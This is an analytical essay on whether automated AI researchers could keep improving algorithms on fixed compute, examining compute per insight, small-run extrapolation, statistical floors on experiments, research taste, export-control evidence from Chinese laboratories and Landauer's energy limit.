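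The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. This is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers in place of people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Ho and Whitfill also want randomised compute budgets, as well as tests of whether algorithms found in small runs work in large ones. They note that only a few organisations have enough compute for the second test.

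One experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that compute may not be the first limit that AI research reaches. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements at low cost, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The cost included both running the agents and running their experiments, so the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute, though better agents may get further.

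### Has a shortage of compute already directed invention?

Gundlach's finding that most past gains depended on scale seems to suggest that automated researchers would make limited progress on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the finding, similar to Hicks's argument about expensive inputs. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a small amount. In a lasting shortage they might look for them, as university researchers already do to some extent. If so, there may be useful algorithms that laboratories haven't found because they weren't looking for them. This is a conjecture, but it means we cannot infer the limits of invention on fixed compute from a period when compute was plentiful.

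Chinese laboratories come closest to a real case of scarcity-driven invention. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of a restricted chip with slower links between chips, until tighter rules stopped its sale in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage traffic over the slow links. This is induced innovation in a narrow sense, since the restriction created the problem they solved.

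DeepSeek put the cost of the final training of V3 at about $5.6 million and stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore shows that training became cheap, but not how much compute DeepSeek spent on each useful finding. Many people nonetheless took it as proof that ingenuity could make up for missing chips.

Later evidence suggests that the shortage still held Chinese developers back. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and planned to use more. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts to research on its next models. Chinese developers have an interest in arguing for more chips, but both statements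 are consistent with invention having eroded the bottleneck without removing it.

By one estimate, Chinese companies divide their compute between experiments and final runs much as OpenAI did. This is harder to interpret, because a laboratory that learned to do each experiment with half the compute might run twice as many, and the split would stay the same.

It is also hard to know what these laboratories would have done without the restrictions. American companies had strong reasons to cut computing costs too, and adopted many of the same methods. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the controls began, so its shortage was never complete. Any laboratory that is catching up can use published findings, so its own research looks cheap because others paid for the experiments.

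The controls also made compute scarce in China while skilled researchers remained as scarce as before. Chinese laboratories had to take researchers' time away from other work to save compute. Automation would instead make cognitive work abundant while the supply of compute stayed much the same. A laboratory with millions of automated researchers could plan and check every experiment far more carefully, but no laboratory has yet been in that position.

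## How far compute per insight could fall

A laboratory with far more automated researchers than compute would want to get more out of each experiment. How much it could save depends on where the compute goes. For each finding that holds in a full-size system,

compute per insight = computation per run × runs per test × tests per finding.

A run trains one system once. A test compares systems that include an idea with systems that don't, and it often takes several runs because results vary by chance. Many ideas fail or work only in small systems, so a finding usually takes several tests. If a run uses 100 units of compute, a test takes 8 runs, and one idea in 20 works, each finding takes an average of 100 × 8 × 20 = 16,000 units. Halving any one of these factors halves the total, but each has its own minimum.

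### Computation per run

The simplest way to reduce compute per insight is to test ideas on smaller models. Developers usually increase model size and training data together, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the data, takes a hundredth of the compute. Researchers can train a few small models of increasing size with and without an idea, plot performance against compute on logarithmic axes, and extend the two lines to full size. If the lines are parallel, the idea saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and if they spread apart, it saves a larger fraction as models grow.

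Extrapolation can work over a long range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But that forecast was for one established recipe, and choosing between two recipes is harder because errors in the slope compound. If an idea's advantage grows 100-fold between the small runs and full size, a 25 per cent error in the slope on a log-log plot gives an estimate of 32-fold or 316-fold.

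Researchers can also stop runs early. Suppose a laboratory has 16 ideas and a complete run uses 1 unit of compute, so testing them all fully uses 16. If it runs all 16 for an eighth of the usual length, continues the best four to the halfway point and finishes only the best one, it uses 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4 units. This fails when the idea that would have won in the end shows slow improvement at first.

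Laboratories probably do much of this already. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which teams debug their ideas in tiny runs, test the better versions in about one small run a week, and scale up only the ideas that pass. Automated researchers would be improving on that practice rather than on one of testing everything at full size.

Faster code saves chip time without changing what a run computes. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. According to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 16-fold with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Such a large gain was possible only because the starting program was slow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50 per cent efficiency can at most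 double in speed. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' capacity when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, so faster code could have sped up that training by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

Better algorithms could reduce compute per insight much further. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They credit algorithmic progress, but because the measure is in hours, faster chips may also have contributed.

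This kind of saving could go on for a long time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that when AI can fully automate AI research, its training will still be between 10^6 and 10^16 times less efficient than it could be. They start from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 operations, a ten-thousandth of what they assume for training such an AI. They then guess how much AI could improve on human learning with better data and learning methods. They acknowledge that the range is mostly guesswork.

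If experiments could stay at a fixed level of performance, the minimum compute per run would therefore be too low to matter for years. But if experiments must grow with the largest training run, better algorithms save no compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates did not settle whether experiments must grow this way.

### What small experiments can miss

Small runs are enough only if the benefits of important ideas can be seen in small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined this for the main advances in language models between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance.

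Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the computation. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total was about 76-fold. But an earlier statistical study of hundreds of models had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

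To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023 and got a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. A better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else only 2.6-fold. The total is 3,360-fold, about half the 6,930-fold that an earlier version of the paper gave. The Transformer and the better balance, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

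Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would make advances like the Transformer harder to discover as well as to use. Their own experiments partly contradict the claim about discovery. A researcher with only the tiny models in those experiments would have seen that the Transformer was ahead and that its lead was growing. Choosing the right design took little compute, even though most of the benefit came later, with bigger models.

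The original research supports the same conclusion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/300 of the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

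Research on how to balance model size and data is a better example of small runs misleading people. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from relatively small runs that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested and diverge beyond it. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models, but also to parameters the team had left out of its count and a setting it had not adjusted for model size. More careful researchers might have caught the last two problems without any large runs.

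*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives another example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so the benefit was easy to overlook. But researchers can calculate the memory savings for a large model without a large run. They need an experiment only to check whether the model's answers get worse.

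Josephson's team also tested three improvements on a model with 165 million parameters and got a combined gain of 3.5-fold. For advances that need scale, he cites gains of 10- to 50-fold, and he takes this as evidence against rapid progress on fixed compute. However, he thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of chips can probably show which of these advances are promising, without constant runs at the largest scale. He and Davidson therefore disagree mostly about how small a run can be and still teach researchers something useful.

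Barnett's data suggest that the compute used to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the experiments behind a published innovation shrank by 37 to 49 per cent a year relative to those runs. A fixed ratio between the two therefore seems unlikely.

The experiments behind published innovations have grown in absolute terms, so compute per innovation has been rising. Barnett expects that in a compute shortage, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. His figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, which may account for much of the compute a finding requires.

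Neither study could include ideas that make small models worse and large ones better, because researchers may never have tried them in large models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such ideas exist but have no example. If they are common, small experiments will keep missing them, no matter how well automated researchers plan the experiments.

### Runs per test

When researchers train the same system twice with different random starting values, they get slightly different results, so a test of a given reliability requires a minimum number of runs. The noise is the standard deviation of results across runs that differ only in these values, and the effect is the true difference an idea makes. To test an idea, researchers compare the average of n runs with it to the average of n runs without it.

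1. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of noise × √(2/n).
2. At the usual 5 per cent level, researchers accept a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. An idea with no effect then passes as a real improvement or a real harm only one time in 20.
3. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a real effect must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, or 2.80 in all.
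4. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × noise × √(2/n) and solving for n gives n = 15.7 × (noise/effect)², or about 16 × (noise/effect)².

Detecting an effect as large as the noise takes 16 runs on each side of the comparison. An effect one third as large takes about 141, and an effect a tenth of that size takes 100 times as many, or about 14,100.

Paired designs lower these numbers. Researchers give both versions the same starting values, the same training data in the same order and the same test questions, so that some of the chance variation affects both and cancels out. If results within a pair correlate at r, the number of pairs needed is 15.7 × (1 − r) × (noise/effect)². A correlation of 0.75 cuts the number from 141 to about 36 pairs. The correlation may be lower when an idea changes a model's design a lot, because training tends to amplify small differences between runs.

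The table applies this to gains in efficiency. In Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.093), so an idea that doubles efficiency lowers the error by 6.2 per cent. The noise is assumed to be 1 per cent of the error.

| Gain in efficiency | Fall in error | Runs on each side, unpaired | Pairs at a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
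| 100% | 6.2% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.7% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 21 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.09% | 1,835 | 459 |

Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies often find gains of about 20 per cent, sometimes a doubling and occasionally a tenfold gain. At this level of noise, such gains take only a few runs to detect. The statistical floor becomes a serious problem once gains of this size are used up. A gain one tenth the size takes 100 times as many runs to detect, and about ten such gains are needed to make the same progress, so the compute needed for a given amount of progress rises about 1,000-fold.

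The floor applies to one question at a time, and researchers can ask several questions with the same runs. If they switch ten ideas on and off independently across 282 runs, each in half of them, they can compare 141 runs with each idea to 141 without it. That takes about 28 runs per idea instead of 282. The ideas must be compatible, and a single bad one can spoil half the runs. They also mustn't interact much, but the gap between 7.9 and 21.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' results shows that real improvements do.

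Researchers can also check results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear, which typically halves the average number of runs. Using more test questions reduces measurement noise without extra training. A question that only an experiment can answer still needs at least one run, so a laboratory that already tests big effects with one or two runs can save almost nothing this way.

### Tests per finding

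A laboratory with good enough judgement, which AI researchers call research taste, would test only ideas that work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines taste to include setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Its creators expect any rapid acceleration to come mainly from improvements in taste. In their model, automated coding helps less as compute for experiments runs short, and progress then accelerates only if AI systems' taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

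In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI systems as good as the best human coders would speed up algorithmic progress 5-fold, systems that also matched the best researchers 25-fold, and systems far beyond the best researchers 250-fold. The first two kinds of system would be equally fast and numerous, so most of the difference between 5 and 25 must come from better research judgement. The comparisons assume no significant growth in compute, so the multipliers are also approximate savings in compute for a given amount of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these estimates rest heavily on intuition.

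Current AI systems have worse taste than people, at least in one test. Anthropic showed models pairs of research proposals and asked which was better, using its researchers' preferences as the answer key. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 50. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would score 77 per cent. The test measures agreement with experts, so it doesn't measure whether a proposal would have led to a finding. A model with better taste than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

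Suppose one idea in 20 works, a judge is equally accurate on good and bad ideas, and the laboratory tests only the ideas the judge approves. The table shows how the number of tests depends on the judge's accuracy. Its second and third accuracies are Anthropic's percentages, used for illustration, although they come from a different task, choosing between two proposals.

| Judge's accuracy | Approved ideas that work | Tests per finding | Saving |
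|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20 | none |
| 60% | 7% | 14 | 1.5-fold |
| 77% | 15% | 6.7 | 3-fold |
| 95% | 50% | 2 | 10-fold |
| 99% | 84% | 1.2 | 17-fold |

The saving cannot exceed 20-fold, because each finding still takes one test. If half of a laboratory's ideas already worked, it could at most halve its testing. A judge with 77 per cent accuracy also rejects almost a quarter of the good ideas. That would be a heavy loss for human researchers, but it matters less when automated researchers can produce ideas with almost no effort.

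Trials of automated researchers don't yet show savings on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. A missed bug can waste a test. They also cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. In a follow-up, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out both kinds of idea, and the ratings of the AI ideas fell more than those of the human ideas. An idea that reviewers rate highly may still need as many tests as any other.

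According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI systems were weak at both choosing and carrying out research. METR's agents also seemed to run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. But these trials involve current systems, and performance on well-defined tasks has improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take a training run to check. The most compute-intensive research would then be the last to benefit.

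### Multiplying the savings

Suppose that smaller runs cut the computation per run 100-fold, paired designs cut the runs per test 4-fold, and better taste cuts the tests per finding 10-fold. The finding that used to take 16,000 units of computation then takes 4 (1 unit per run × 2 runs per test × 2 tests), a 4,000-fold saving. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how a 2,500-fold speed-up might happen in a similar way, with 10 times better choices of experiment, 5 times as much learning from each one, and fewer bugs.

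Compute per finding falls far less if some runs cannot shrink. Suppose a tenth of the original compute, 1,600 units per finding, goes to runs near full scale that confirm the results of smaller ones. The other 14,400 units fall to 3.6, but the total is still about 1,604, a reduction of only about 10-fold. Because the two parts add together, the confirming runs limit the total reduction however little compute the other runs need.

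| Share of original compute that must stay near full scale | Total saving |
|---|---|
| none | 4,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 800-fold |
| 1% | 98-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold |
| 30% | 3.3-fold |

The share matters far more than the exact savings elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell where any real laboratory falls in the table.

The share itself might fall. A laboratory could confirm ten findings in one large run instead of ten, which would move it from the fourth row to the third. It could also leave the final confirmation to the next model it trains for customers, since it has to pay for that run anyway. But if the combined system performs badly, the laboratory may not know which change caused the problem, and finding out would take more large runs or very good judgement.

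The three savings may also partly offset one another. A run with a hundredth of the compute may be noisier, so each test would need more runs. If small runs are a poor guide to large ones, more ideas will pass the small test and fail at full size, so each finding will take more tests. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain almost threefold. Multiplying the savings on experiments could overstate the total saving in the same way.

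Researchers' guesses suggest a smaller saving, at least if they keep working roughly as they do now. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers said that with a tenth of the compute, they would progress 40 per cent more slowly. They would then make 60 per cent of the progress with 10 per cent of the compute, so each unit of progress would take about a sixth as much compute. Millions of automated researchers could presumably do better. Eli Lifland, one of the creators of the AI Futures model, expects them to move to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. The model leaves this shift out, so he makes his own forecast somewhat faster.

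How far AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips would depend on whether compute per insight fell 10-fold or 4,000-fold. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, a 10-fold fall would keep progress faster than today's until efficiency had risen 10-fold, and a 4,000-fold fall would do so until it had risen 4,000-fold.

### Could anything replace the experiment?

To avoid the floors altogether, a laboratory would need another way to learn whether an idea works in a full-size system, and mathematics can sometimes provide one. Nine of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations to develop, and several of these were faster ways to do exactly the same calculation. Researchers don't have to train a model to check whether mathematically identical procedures give the same results. They still have to measure the speed, which can take many chips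 for a short time.

The bottleneck is largely gone for ideas that theory can establish by itself. But many of these ideas can yield only limited gains, because an exact rewrite can save no more compute than the hardware wastes. The largest gains have come from new model designs, and no theory yet predicts how a new design will perform.

Simulation helps engineers because running a calculation costs less than building a physical prototype. An aircraft maker can use it to replace many wind-tunnel tests. An AI experiment is already a calculation, so simulating it exactly takes as many operations as running it. A simulation that uses fewer operations has to leave something out, as a small model does, and researchers then need to check whether the missing part mattered.

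Laboratories also have records of thousands of past runs, which automated researchers could study more thoroughly than people have, but such records are weak evidence about causes. The statistical study that found a 22,000-fold gain drew on hundreds of published models. Gundlach and colleagues report a criticism that its estimate may be about ten times too high, because newer models had both better algorithms and more compute. Records may be more useful for training research taste, although they contain little about designs nobody has tried.

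Forethought's research note suggests that automated researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, but this is far from feasible. If all 8 billion people on Earth did one multiplication or addition a minute without rest, they would need about 9,500 years to do the operations behind the original Transformer paper. An AI system would use far more compute this way than by running the experiment directly. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion operations to produce one fragment of a word. If it needed 50 fragments to work through a multiplication, it would use 10 trillion operations to do one. Thinking saves compute only when it produces an argument that makes most of the arithmetic unnecessary, in which case the saving comes from theory or taste.

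### Energy per operation

Physics also sets a minimum for the energy that computing takes, which is separate from the amount of computing an insight needs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so it uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. Even if each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would be using more than 200,000 times Landauer's minimum. In principle, computers that erase no information could go below that minimum.

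Energy per insight is energy per operation multiplied by operations per insight. Landauer's limit applies to energy per operation, and the floors on experiments apply to operations per insight. A chip that needed a thousandth of the energy per operation would let a power station support a thousand times as many operations, but a test of a small effect would still take 141 runs on each side. A laboratory whose chips are fixed gains nothing from the remaining distance to Landauer's limit, because getting closer to the limit would take new hardware.
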